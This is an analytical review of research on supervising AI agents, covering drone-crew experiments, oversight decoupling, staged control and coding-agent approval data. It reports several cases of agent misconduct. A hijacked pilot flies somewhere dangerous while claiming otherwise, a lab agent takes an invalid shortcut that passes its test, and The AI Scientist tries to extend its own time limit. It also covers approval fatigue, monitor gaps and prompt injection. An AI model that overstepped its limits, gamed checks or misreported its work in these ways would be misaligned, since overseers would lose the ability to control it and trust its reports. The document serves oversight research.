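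Richard and colleagues are also sceptical of approval as a safeguard. When a system continually proposes new tasks for military units, it determines how many proposals an officer has to judge, and the officer has the least time for each when events move fastest. They recommend recording when officers reject a proposal and why. But few rejections could mean either that the proposals are good or that officers approve them out of habit, so interpreting the record would also require some independent judgment of the proposals.

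Richard and colleagues rely mostly on older automation research to argue that agents are harder to supervise. That research includes the 2014 meta-analysis whose relevance to professionals Jamieson and Skraaning dispute. Richard and colleagues identify supervision as a problem but leave its assessment to future research, because it requires studies with human participants. They also acknowledge that classified programmes may already have addressed some of the gaps they found in public documents.

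They are more optimistic about narrow claims than broad ones. Testers may be able to justify trusting an agent in a limited role under stated conditions, or to show that software checks the agent's most consequential actions against rules before they take effect. These limits resemble those of a play, but the software must enforce them on actions nobody listed in advance.

Such a check could block an unauthorised strike, but it would pass three permitted plans that contradict each other. Software could catch the contradiction only if each sub-agent stated the positions and times it had assumed in a form the software could compare. The agents in these scenarios often pass on their results as plain-language summaries, and a summary of the supply plan could easily leave out that the unit has to be there on Tuesday.

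## Experiments with a synthetic pilot in a drone crew

A sub-agent that plans deliveries well is still hard to work with if it doesn't mention when a unit has to be in place. Researchers in Arizona studied this kind of problem in crews of three that flew a simulated drone. In some crews the pilot was a software agent that worked alongside a human navigator and a human photographer, neither of whom supervised it.

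Such a crew is a human-AI team as the National Academies define it, with one or more people and one or more AI systems that have to collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. They add that calling a group a team doesn't make its members equal in ability, responsibility or authority.

### The crew's task

The crew had to take good photographs of a series of targets, communicating by text chat. For each target, three exchanges had to happen in order. First, the navigator, who planned the route, told the pilot about the target and any limits on speed or altitude. The pilot and the photographer then agreed on a speed and altitude that suited the camera. Finally, the photographer told the other two whether the photograph was good. If the pilot learned too late that the photographer needed a higher altitude, the crew lost time at the target.

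The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the synthetic pilot with ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking that simulates processes such as retrieving a memory. The pilot had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, but it still struggled with the many ways people write. The researchers therefore gave participants a template. The navigator was to write full sentences without abbreviations and put everything about a target into one message. If the navigator split the information across messages, the photographer might send a request about the current target in between, and the pilot might apply it to the next target.

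### Thirty crews and three kinds of pilot

In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) compared 30 crews. The pilot was the software in ten crews, an inexperienced student in another ten, and an experimenter who knew the task well in the rest. The experimenter followed a script for asking the others for information and passing it on at the right moments. Seventy students took part, and each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes. McNeese, Demir and colleagues later published the comparison in a journal as *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018).

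The averages were as follows. The first three scores start at 1,000 and lose points for mistakes or delays:

| Measure | Synthetic pilot | Inexperienced human pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team performance | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own performance | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Target processing | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Experimenters' rating of teamwork, from 1 to 5 | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
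| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Crews with an expert pilot did best on every measure. Team scores did not differ significantly between crews with the synthetic pilot and ordinary human crews (p = 0.18), and Cooke and colleagues concluded that the two performed about equally well under normal conditions. But ten crews in each group are too few to show that the two kinds are equally good. The synthetic pilot also stopped responding in four of its 50 missions, even though its crewmates had sent it clear, timely messages. The researchers treated those scores as missing and estimated them statistically, so the average does not fully reflect the agent's worst failures.

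The difference in target processing scores was significant. A crew loses one point for every second the aircraft spends within range of a target, and 200 points for a bad or missed photograph. The 46-point gap between the synthetic pilot's crews and the inexperienced human crews could therefore mean 46 extra seconds at each target, or roughly one more failed photograph in every four targets. The team score also counts alarms and missed targets and gives most weight to the rate of good photographs, which may be why the two measures rank the crews differently.

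Crews with the synthetic pilot got worse between the first mission and the fifth, while crews with an expert improved over the first four missions. The overall test found no significant difference between the groups' trends (p = 0.17), and the fifth mission was deliberately harder than the others, so these results do not establish that people learn to work together while this agent did not.

In 120 earlier test runs with simple software agents as its crewmates, the synthetic pilot averaged 889 points for its own performance, well above the inexperienced human pilots' 765. With human crewmates it averaged 608, and its scores varied about three times as much as the inexperienced pilots' scores. The simple agents presumably sent it the information it needed in a form it could use. Testing the pilot only with software agents would have overstated how well it would do in a crew with people.

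### Information before anyone asks for it

The researchers distinguish between pushing information (offering it before anyone asks) and pulling it (requesting it). A pilot who tells the photographer the planned altitude on the way to a target is pushing. If the photographer has to ask for it, the photographer is pulling, and has to ask again if the pilot doesn't answer.

Crews with the synthetic pilot relied more on pulling than on pushing. They gave fewer status updates than the other crews and repeated more requests. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) explains that the agent could communicate and identify its own needs, but did not identify its crewmates' needs in time. Pushing was also associated with better team performance and better team situation awareness, which the researchers measured by how well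 crews handled unexpected events, such as a new target in the middle of a mission. The odds of dealing with such an event were about a quarter as high for the inexperienced human crews as for the expert's crews, and about a seventh as high for the synthetic pilot's crews. The difference between the inexperienced human crews and the synthetic pilot's crews was not significant.

The expert's crews inquired about each other's status more than any other group, averaging 17.9 inquiries in the first mission and 12.7 in the last, so they don't fit a rule that crews should push more information and pull less. The human beginners' crews went from 14.2 to 7.4, while the synthetic pilot's crews stayed below six throughout. The expert's script included well-timed questions, which seem to have helped. The synthetic pilot's crews were mainly quiet, and both pushed and pulled less information.

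The instructions may have contributed to this. Only the crews with the synthetic pilot had to put everything into one message, and a navigator who writes this way sends fewer messages than one who chats freely. Some of the missing updates could therefore result from the agent's poor grasp of language rather than its poor teamwork.

Believing that the pilot is synthetic may also change how a crew works. In an earlier experiment with 20 crews, every pilot was human, but the researchers told half of the crews that the pilot was synthetic. Those crews liked the pilot more, felt less workload in later missions and made more suggestions to the pilot. They also planned less and processed targets less efficiently, even though their pilot could use ordinary language. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the navigators and photographers in these crews said yes when asked whether they had suspected that the pilot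 was human. Cooke and colleagues attribute the high figure to the leading question, but it leaves some doubt about how many people believed that the pilot was synthetic.

When one member changes how the rest of the crew communicate, as the pilot did, Demir and colleagues call it entrainment. Entrainment can help, as it did in the expert's crews, and Cooke and colleagues suggest that a skilled synthetic teammate could train a crew just by asking for and giving information at the right times.

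### How rigid the coordination was

The researchers measured how repetitive a crew's coordination was from the timing of its members' messages, ignoring their content. For each minute of a 40-minute mission, they recorded which members had sent a message, and then they searched the record for repeated patterns. If the navigator writes in one minute, the pilot in the next and the photographer in the third, and the same sequence occurs ten minutes later, the repetition forms a diagonal line on a chart that compares every minute with every other.

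Determinism is the percentage of all the recurring points on the chart that belong to such lines. It is 0 per cent if no sequence ever repeats and 100 per cent if the crew's pattern repeats perfectly. Demir and colleagues give one example crew for each kind of pilot:

| Pilot | Determinism of the example crew | How the researchers describe the group |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 52% | Rigid |
| Inexperienced human | 34% | Unstable |
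| Expert | 47% | Metastable, meaning neither rigid nor unstable |

They conclude that crews do worst at the two extremes, because a rigid crew cannot adjust to surprises and an unstable one has no routine to rely on. This is plausible, but the metastable crews also had the expert, whose skill could explain both their good results and their coordination. Each figure also comes from a single crew. A high score can mean that a crew has stopped talking, because silence counts as perfect repetition. The example crew with the synthetic pilot scored high partly because all three members were silent for several minutes at a time.

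Crews chosen as examples can also exaggerate a difference. From the earlier experiment on beliefs, Demir and colleagues show one crew that thought its pilot was synthetic, with 77.6 per cent determinism, and one that knew its pilot was human, with 46 per cent. Cooke and colleagues had compared determinism across all 20 crews in 2016 and found no significant difference (p = 0.23), although later analyses did report steadier coordination in the crews that believed their pilot was synthetic. The measures of communication described above are better evidence that the crews with a synthetic pilot coordinated poorly.

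### Failures and a hijacked pilot

A third experiment examined what crews did when something went wrong. Twenty crews flew ten missions each, in two sessions a week or two apart. This time a trained experimenter played the synthetic pilot and imitated the agent's limited language, so that the researchers could decide exactly when it failed. There were three kinds of failure:

| Failure | What happened | How the crews did |
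|---|---|---|
| Automation failure | One member's screen lost information or showed it wrongly for a while | Overcame more of them as the missions went on |
| Autonomy failure | The pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what came next | Overcame fewer of them as the missions went on |
| Cyber-attack | The pilot flew to a site known to be dangerous and claimed otherwise | Mostly failed to deal with it |

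The crews' general performance improved over the ten missions, and they volunteered more information and requested less. However, they became worse at handling the synthetic pilot's failures. They may have relied on the pilot more as the missions went smoothly, which research on complacency would predict, but the experiment did not establish the cause.

The attack is the closest these studies come to an agent with an unwanted sub-goal. The screens could keep working normally while the pilot flew competently towards a place where it should not go and sent reassuring messages. In one poorly performing crew, the photographer either did not notice or did not anticipate what the others needed. One crew that did well communicated more often during every failure and overcame them all, including the attack.

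The attack came only once, near the end of the last and busiest mission, so the crews had no practice with it and little time to spare. Their poor results don't show how much of the difficulty came from the pilot's false messages. An attacker's lie also differs from an agent's mistake about what its task includes.

### The 2022 review

In 2022 Thomas O'Neill and his colleagues published a review of 76 empirical papers on teams of people and autonomous agents. O'Neill, in *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, lists its main findings:

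- Teams with an agent tended to perform worse than teams made up only of people.
- More autonomy for the agent tended to give better results.
- Training people and agents to work as a team helped consistently.
- The quality of communication mattered more consistently than how often members communicated.
- Agents needed to become better at anticipating what others needed.

The review's first and last findings closely match the results from the drone crews, but they are only partly independent of those results. Eighteen of the 76 papers reviewed used the same simulated drone task, and the review's main examples of all-human teams doing better come from the synthetic pilot project. The review also cites work in which teams with agents did better, probably because the agents helped to manage the workload.

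The finding about autonomy is evidence that people benefit when a machine takes over more of a known job, but it does not extend to a machine that adds new jobs. The review counted software as an autonomous agent from level 5 of the ten-level list of 2000, at which it carries out its own suggestion if a person approves. Fifteen papers compared different amounts of autonomy, and in 11 of them greater autonomy meant that the agent performed more of the tasks. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a later review, is more cautious and finds that greater autonomy is neither always helpful nor always harmful. The outcome depends on how people and AI share control, how smoothly responsibility passes between them, and whether the people can still follow what is going on.

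O'Neill also points out that all the research took place in laboratories, with student teams formed for the study and simulated tasks with few real consequences. Seventy of the papers measured performance, but only 15 measured coordination. Almost none tracked how their measures changed over time, which leaves a serious gap in research on how a crew gets used to an agent over several months.

### Too little initiative and too much

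The synthetic pilot met the conditions of bounded autonomy fairly well. It could send messages and change the aircraft's heading, speed and altitude. It had a fixed model of its task, and everyone knew that the navigator chose the route. When coordination broke down, the pilot had usually done too little, for example by failing to say something useful or to reply.

The web-page agent had the opposite problem when it changed a cache that nobody had mentioned. It changed the server settings on its own initiative but did not tell the teams that relied on them. Designers who read the drone experiments as a general argument for more initiative could make such an agent worse. They would do better to separate initiative in communicating from initiative in acting.

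The experiments support the first kind of initiative, at least for a small crew whose members have different information and little time. They did not test the second, since no pilot in them was free to redesign the mission. They also don't show that current agents communicate badly, because much of the synthetic pilot's trouble came from its difficulty with ordinary sentences, which language models handle far better. However, knowing when another person needs a piece of information is a separate skill that fluent language doesn't guarantee.

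### Newer agents in teams

Some recent results suggest that language models can be too active in a group. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compared groups of language models with groups of people in a coordination game. The models changed their choices more erratically than people did and were more inclined to act. A pilot with these tendencies might send the photographer three different altitudes before reaching the target. But the models included Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, which were no longer the newest in 2026. Groups made up only of models also don't show how people would respond to them.

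*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) tested an agent that adapts to an unfamiliar human partner. In data from 119 participants, teams scored significantly higher with this agent than with either of two comparison agents. People also found the teamwork more fluent and trusted the agent more than one of the two. The result is encouraging, given the weakness that held back the synthetic pilot, but an agent can adapt to how its partner works without changing the task itself. The study excluded runs with inactive participants, which makes sense for research on cooperation but leaves out the inattentive partners who matter most for oversight.

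*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the experiment closest to the web-page team's situation. Kotalwar, Das and Rosé ran 1,482 sessions in which AI agents and simulated people worked on data-analysis problems in a shared workspace, and varied who was on the team and how its members coordinated. Adding collaborators could lower performance when the team had no structure for coordinating them.

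Kotalwar and colleagues then gave the teams a shared memory and approval gates, which required a designated simulated person to approve certain actions before they went ahead. Performance improved, most clearly in teams of three. Responsibilities also became clearer, and members' expertise had more influence on what the team did.

But a simulated person can review the fortieth request as carefully as the first, whereas a real one may be tired or busy by then. The sessions are therefore better evidence of where to put an approval gate than of how well a person would use it.

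## The 2026 argument that shared awareness no longer secures control

The drone experiments belong to a tradition in which researchers expect teams to improve with practice, as members notice and correct differences in their expectations and gradually need fewer messages. In March 2026, Bowen Lou, Tian Lu, T. S. Raghu and Yingjie Zhang argued that practice may have the opposite effect when one member is an AI agent that revises its own plans. They added that a person can share an agent's understanding of the work and still lose control.

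### Shared mental models

A team can have situation awareness without everyone knowing the same things. In a drone crew, the navigator has to know the route and the photographer has to know the camera, but each needs to know only the parts of the other's work that affect their own.

Members keep their awareness aligned mainly through shared mental models. A mental model is a person's working picture of a job, which they use to interpret what they see and to predict what comes next. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review of research on people working with autonomous machines, lists four subjects that teammates' models can cover. For the web-page team, they might include:

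- Equipment: what the cache stores and which pages use it.
- The task: measure the loading time before and after each change.
- The members: the agent writes good code but doesn't know the other teams.
- Their interactions: the agent asks before it edits the page's code.

People build these models through training, briefings and, above all, working together. Suppose the engineer expects the agent to shrink the images, but the agent instead delays loading them until a visitor scrolls down. The engineer asks why, learns that most visitors never scroll that far, and can then predict the agent's next choice a little better.

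Lou and colleagues find two assumptions behind this account: that repeated interaction corrects differences, and that the things people are trying to understand, such as the task, their teammates' behaviour and the goals, stay stable enough for the corrections to add up. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) had emphasised agents' ability to learn and adapt as part of their change from passive tools to active collaborators. In the 2026 paper, that adaptability also threatens the second assumption.

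### Three kinds of uncertainty

By "open-ended agency" Lou and colleagues mean that an agent can revise its actions, its outputs and even its objectives in ways that nobody can fully specify beforehand or fully verify afterwards. They divide the resulting uncertainty into three kinds:

| Kind | What people can't be sure of | When it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory uncertainty | What the agent will do next | During a job | It finishes the images and turns to the cache |
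| Epistemic uncertainty | How well grounded its output is | With each output | It blames the images for the delay in a fluent report based on one measurement |
| Regime uncertainty | Which abilities, limits and objectives govern it | From one job to the next | After a model update, it prefers different repairs |

Trajectory uncertainty weakens correction because the agent can revise its understanding of the task faster than a person can follow. Early steps also restrict later ones. If the agent decides in its first minute that the images are causing the problem, the engineer may not check until the agent has rewritten the image code and its helpers have built on the new version. The engineer then corrects details of the image handling, although the mistake was in the diagnosis. The engineer and the agent may agree sooner than two people would, but on a worse understanding of the problem.

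Epistemic uncertainty makes mistakes harder to notice. Each of the agent's reports can look reasonable, so the team may never question a series of small departures from what it wanted. Lou and colleagues cite experiments in which advice from an algorithm anchored people's judgment even when they had opportunities to correct it.

They also describe a loop they call feedback endogeneity. The agent learns from the engineer's replies, but its own earlier reports have influenced those replies. If it reports mainly loading times, the engineer will tend to praise faster loading, and the agent may conclude that speed is all the team cares about. It then includes even less about anything else in its next report.

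Regime uncertainty means that a correction can stop working over time, which Lou and colleagues call corrective obsolescence. The engineer may spend weeks getting the agent to mention every change that affects other teams, and then a new model may follow the same instruction more loosely. Lou and colleagues expect such gaps to stay hidden while an agent's priorities shift slowly, then appear abruptly. They don't estimate how large a shift would expose them.

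### Projection congruence

Lou and colleagues build on projection, the third level of situation awareness. They define projection congruence as the degree to which a person and an AI anticipate similar futures and give similar weight to competing objectives over time. Two teammates can agree on every fact and still have low projection congruence because one would accept a risk that the other wouldn't.

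Suppose the engineer and the agent agree that the page takes four seconds to load and that large images are part of the reason. The engineer cares equally about speed and up-to-date prices, while the agent gives nearly all the weight to speed. Both would compress the images, and then the next twenty, because smaller images make the page faster without affecting any price.

The difference in priorities affects the agent's behaviour only when speed and accuracy conflict. The twenty good edits therefore don't show how the agent will handle the cache, where saving half a second may mean showing prices that are a day out of date. An engineer who gives the agent more freedom after a run of good edits is relying on evidence from cases without that conflict.

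To find out beforehand which the agent would choose, the engineer could give it that choice on a copy of the website. This would be a better test than asking the agent, because Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour.

Researchers don't yet have an accepted way to measure projection congruence. Lou and colleagues suggest examining how far ahead the agent plans, how many alternatives it considers and how often it revises them. They would also compare the range of futures each side expects, since a single prediction from each could match by luck. People can't easily read current models' priorities directly, so researchers would probably have to infer them from choices like the one about the cache.

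### Oversight decoupling

Lou and colleagues use the term "oversight decoupling" for when people are well informed about the state of the task but can't see how the agent's decision policy (whatever determines which action it picks in a given situation) is changing. The supervisor still has the formal power to intervene, but sees coherent results, infers that everything is under control, and has no sign that intervention is needed.

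The cache change is not a clear example. The agent may have followed one policy throughout, such as trying the easiest change that makes the page faster, and reached the cache only because it had run out of images. In that case, only its plan changed. The engineer still lacked important information, but a list of the agent's planned changes would have provided it.

A clearer case would be an agent that looks after the website for six months and has permission to decide how long its own pages stay in the cache. At first it never caches a page with prices for more than a few minutes. The engineers praise every gain in speed, these successes accumulate in the agent's memory, and it gradually accepts older prices. The weekly report correctly shows that the pages load faster, and everyone understands it, but nobody can tell from it that the agent now makes choices it would have rejected in the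 first month.

That example is invented, but researchers have observed part of the problem. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those results across the group, but it used a single fly to represent all of them.

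That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the result was within the permitted margin and passed the test. The scientists discovered the invalid shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

The fly case is good evidence that a correct result can hide an unacceptable method. It isn't evidence of drift, because everything happened in one run. The scientists also found the problem in the agent's records, whereas under full decoupling the records would not have revealed it.

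The same laboratory has a partial remedy. In another task, an agent had to identify when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which alternate when a fly walks. If the two lines don't alternate, he can see at a glance that something went wrong earlier in the analysis, without reading the agent's log.

The web-page team could similarly have software compare the displayed prices with the current ones every few minutes. This would catch outdated prices however the agent's policy had changed, which suggests that people can sometimes keep control without seeing the policy. But such checks cover only harms that someone has anticipated, and they can miss even some of those. In the fly study, for example, the plot can still look plausible when every label is shifted by one video frame.

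### Staged control

Lou and colleagues want people to stop treating delegation as a single handover. Under staged control, authority comes in portions, and people can pause it or take it back at points they have set in advance. They give three examples of when an agent should need fresh authorisation:

| The agent is about to | On the web-page job |
|---|---|
| Extend its plan beyond the original task | Change the shared cache |
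| Commit resources irreversibly | Delete the original images after compressing them |
| Delegate part of the work to outside tools or systems | Start the two helper agents |

Supervisors should also be able to see the agent's intermediate sub-goals, the trade-offs it is making and what prompted it to revise a plan. Without this information, they would have little basis for approving or rejecting a plan.

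The rule about irreversible commitments is probably the easiest to enforce, since software can detect a deletion or a payment whatever its purpose. The rule about scope works only if the team has set a boundary, which it hadn't done for the cache. The delegation rule needs narrowing because agents do most of their work through tools, so applying it literally could stop the agent every few seconds.

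Mitchell and colleagues describe a problem with frequent stops, approval fatigue, in which users who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. Users seem to want something closer to staged control. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, while another two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. The sample is small, and the survey doesn't show that users would spot a mistake at a milestone.

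A supervisor has to understand the work that led to a request in order to judge it. Passi and Singh cite a study in which a system of five agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The messages contained 7,230 words, which would take roughly half an hour to read. They argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the agent, can observe its work and have real control over it. In the systems they studied, builders gave more attention to intervention than to knowledge and observation, partly because adding a confirmation prompt is often easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done.

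Staged control is also poorly matched to the problem it is supposed to solve. In the six-month example, the agent stays within its task, does nothing irreversible and delegates nothing. It only becomes more tolerant of old prices, so none of the three rules would make it stop. Lou and colleagues call for policy changes to be more visible, but their example checkpoints mostly catch changes of plan.

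The team could add another checkpoint every month and whenever the underlying model changed, giving the agent the same set of old decisions and comparing its answers with its earlier ones. If it now stored prices for a day instead of five minutes, the engineers would have a reason to look more closely. An agent's answers can vary between attempts, so the team would have to repeat each question several times.

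### Supervision and teaming

Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, had also concluded that older approaches fit newer AI poorly. They wrote about foundation models, which learn from vast amounts of data and can serve many purposes, and drew their examples mainly from defence. They compared supervisory control with teaming, in which people and machines adjust their roles as they work.

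They give five reasons why supervision is a poor fit:

- The models process information too fast, and too much of it, for a person to check in time.
- They can't reliably recognise and report what they are unable to do.
- They don't always behave the same way, so an operator can't easily tell what is abnormal.
- An interface that shows enough to judge them may overwhelm the operator.
- People who feel less in control also tend to feel less responsible.

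Tsamados and colleagues also point out that foundation models can do more than earlier automation but depend more on people to write instructions, check answers and try again. A supervisor who steps in only when something goes wrong exercises what they call negative control. They think these models also need positive control, in which people contribute to the work throughout.

Teaming allows for that, but it requires the members to share a picture of their tasks, roles and limits, and to communicate in both directions. They also have to be able to commit to an action so that others can rely on it. Finally, they need conventions, which usually develop as they work together.

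The shared picture is probably the hardest of these to achieve, because foundation models are unpredictable and hard to interpret. Tsamados and colleagues also listed a lack of reasoning and planning as an obstacle, but this is much less true of 2026 agents. There has also been little testing in real workplaces, realistic experiments are expensive, and researchers lack clear measures of whether a team is acting within the law.

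They still think teaming is the better framework and has the smaller difficulties. But they add that in some settings people may tolerate so little risk that they shouldn't use such a system even with human control. They also say supervision could become the main approach again if developers moved to more predictable kinds of AI.

Tsamados and colleagues expect conventions to make teammates more predictable and an established team to be less likely to trust a machine too much. Lou and colleagues doubt that experience brings these benefits. For example, an engineer who has spent months getting an agent to ask about shared settings will rely on that convention and may check the agent less often. If an update makes the agent less reliable about asking, the engineer is worse off than someone who never trusted the convention.

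But commitment could help with staged control. If the agent committed to editing only the page's files for the next hour, software could flag the first edit to any other file. The team wouldn't have to predict the agent's whole plan or measure its priorities.

### How far the older theory stretches

Lou and colleagues call their paper a commentary, and it contains no new data. Much of it consists of research questions, and many of its central claims are about what may happen. Few people would dispute that repeated interaction may sometimes increase a misunderstanding, but the claim is useful only with evidence about when and how often this happens.

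Lou and colleagues also limit the analysis to one person and one agent, to keep it manageable. This could overstate the problem, because people outside the pair also notice what the agent does. The team whose page shows yesterday's prices will probably complain, which will correct the engineer's picture of what the agent is doing. The limit could also understate the problem, since several agents can develop different expectations of each other as well as of the people. Lou and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility and leave it for later work.

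Regime uncertainty arises from decisions people make about model updates and new tools. Often the person who decides works for the supplier, and the engineer hears nothing about it. This is a serious problem, but it is mostly about who is responsible for informing whom. A company can ask for notice of updates, test each one and record what changed. Lou and colleagues partly agree, concluding that shared awareness needs support from institutions that settle authority and incentives.

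The memory that an agent accumulates as it works is harder to manage this way, although a team can inspect or reset it. An agent's interference with its own limits is also harder to manage. Passi and Singh recount a test of The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments ran over the time allowed, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

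Human colleagues change their plans too, and an engineer might alter the cache and forget to tell anyone. Lou and colleagues reply that shared norms and accountability constrain people in a way that they don't constrain agents. An engineer usually expects to answer to the other teams. But norms often fail among people, and an employer can restore some accountability by making a named person responsible for what the agent does.

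Research on human teams is also less optimistic than the commentary suggests. *On the same page?* is a plan to study where mental models converge and diverge among members of Canadian laboratories that run a common experiment. *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale* treats shared models as varying with a team's circumstances. *Adaptive Team Performance* distinguishes how similar members' models are from how accurate they are, judged against an expert's. A team can therefore agree and be wrong, as when the engineer and the agent quickly settle on the wrong diagnosis.

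Some of this stretching has already begun. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* reports that researchers are moving from fixed ideas of shared knowledge to models based on interaction. Lou and colleagues themselves keep all three levels of situation awareness and change only what people have to be aware of.

Mitchell and colleagues offer a different argument for the older theory. They apply the work of Bainbridge and Endsley to AI agents and argue that overseeing them gradually damages the attention and skills that oversight requires. On this view, the engineer misses a bad change because they have approved hundreds of good ones and no longer write much code themselves, and the agent's policy may not have changed at all. Theirs is a position paper, so it doesn't settle the matter either, although it draws on studies of how people use AI.

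The two explanations call for different remedies. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and preserving their skills, none of which would help if the agent's records omitted the relevant change. Giving the same records to a rested and experienced engineer could show which explanation is right. If the second engineer finds the problem, the first engineer's attention or skill was probably at fault. If not, the information was probably missing.

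The older theory seems able to describe most of what Lou and colleagues are worried about. It is less helpful for detecting that a teammate's policy has changed when all the visible work is still good. "Oversight decoupling" is a useful name for that problem, but nobody has shown how common it is. Studies of developers at work, such as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), show how people oversee agents, not whether an agent's policy has drifted.

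Testing the argument would require an experiment that follows the same people over many sessions. Some would work with an agent whose policy stays fixed, and others with one whose priorities shift slowly while its results still look good. Before each session, participants would predict what the agent would do when two objectives conflict, and say how confident they were. If Lou and colleagues are right, the first group's predictions should improve, while the second group's should stop improving or get worse, even though its members remain just as confident.

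The drone crews' growing trouble with their pilot's failures hints at this, but complacency would explain it equally well. The new experiment would also need a third group, whose teammate is a person secretly instructed to change priorities at the same rate. If that group's predictions were wrong just as often, the problem would be hidden changes of priority, whether a person or an AI agent makes them.

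## How people supervise coding agents in practice

An experiment that follows people over many sessions with an agent would be expensive, but software developers already work with the same agents every day. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. Nearly half of the actions agents took through its public API, which other firms use to build products on those models, were in software engineering, far more than in any other field.

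The most detailed figures are for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A developer types a request, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes, it asks a question, or the developer interrupts it. Anthropic calls each stretch of work a turn. By default the developer has to approve each action first, but they can switch on auto-approve so the agent acts without waiting for them.

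People often have a second chance to supervise the agent's work after the session, when the developer submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the shared code. This review covers different things from supervision during the session. A reviewer sees the new image code but may never learn that the agent also changed a server setting.

### Approving less and interrupting more

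Anthropic is measuring its own product, and it has an interest in showing that people can safely give that product more freedom. Claude also did much of the classifying, such as judging how complex a task was, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions themselves. The counts of approvals and interruptions depend less on such judgments:

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
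|---|---|---|
| Sessions on full auto-approve | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On the web-page job, an engineer might approve every image edit in the first week, but by the third month let the agent run and interrupt only when it starts rewriting the database queries.

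The interpretation is reasonable, but other explanations also fit the figures. Because manual approval is the default, some of the increase in auto-approve may come from people finding the setting they wanted all along. The auto-approve figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study in February, a user had to average about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from others from the start, and people who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it before reaching that point.

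Another weakness of the interruption rate is that Anthropic calculates it per turn, and turns can vary in length. Suppose a new user's turns contain 10 actions each and an experienced user's contain 40. Over 100 turns, the new user interrupts 5 times in 1,000 actions, or once every 200. The experienced user interrupts 9 times in 4,000 actions, or about once every 444. These turn lengths are invented, but they show how someone can interrupt a larger share of turns while interrupting less often per action. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input.

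On the public API, Claude detected some human involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none. People therefore seem to be less involved where the agent has the most choices to make. As Anthropic says, approving every step of a long job is impractical, which explains the lower involvement but does not make it safe.

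Most of the actions were low-risk. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A change to the shared cache would probably count as reversible, because an engineer can reset it, although some customers would already have seen the wrong prices.

### What a 93 per cent approval rate means

Users who are asked to approve a coding agent's actions nearly always do. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports a 93 per cent approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts. The blog gu-log (2026) links the figure to an Anthropic engineering post from March 2026 and calls manual approval at that rate "security theater".

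The approval rate alone doesn't justify that conclusion. If 20 out of 1,000 requests would do harm, a careful developer might reject those 20 and another 50 because they would prefer a different approach. A careless developer who rejects 70 at random would stop only one or two of the harmful ones. Both approve 93 per cent of requests. To tell them apart, someone would have to know which requests were harmful.

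Approval times would be better evidence of whether people read the commands they approve. If people approve a long command within a second, they can't have read it. Gu-log describes the approvals as instant but gives no times.

The March post introduced auto mode, in which another AI model decides whether an action may go ahead. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, argued in August 2026 that this is better than asking people to confirm every few steps, because people get confirmation fatigue. But he pointed out that auto mode would have let the action through in 11 per cent of the cases under discussion. He worries less about accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, than about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads.

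Because a machine does the checking in auto mode, a low number of approvals by the developer is little indication of how closely they are watching. Anthropic's usage study came out a month before the post on auto mode, so its figures don't show how people supervise agents in that mode.

### When the agent stops to ask

Stopping doesn't depend only on the person. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Claude sorted the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The most common were:

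| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
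| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

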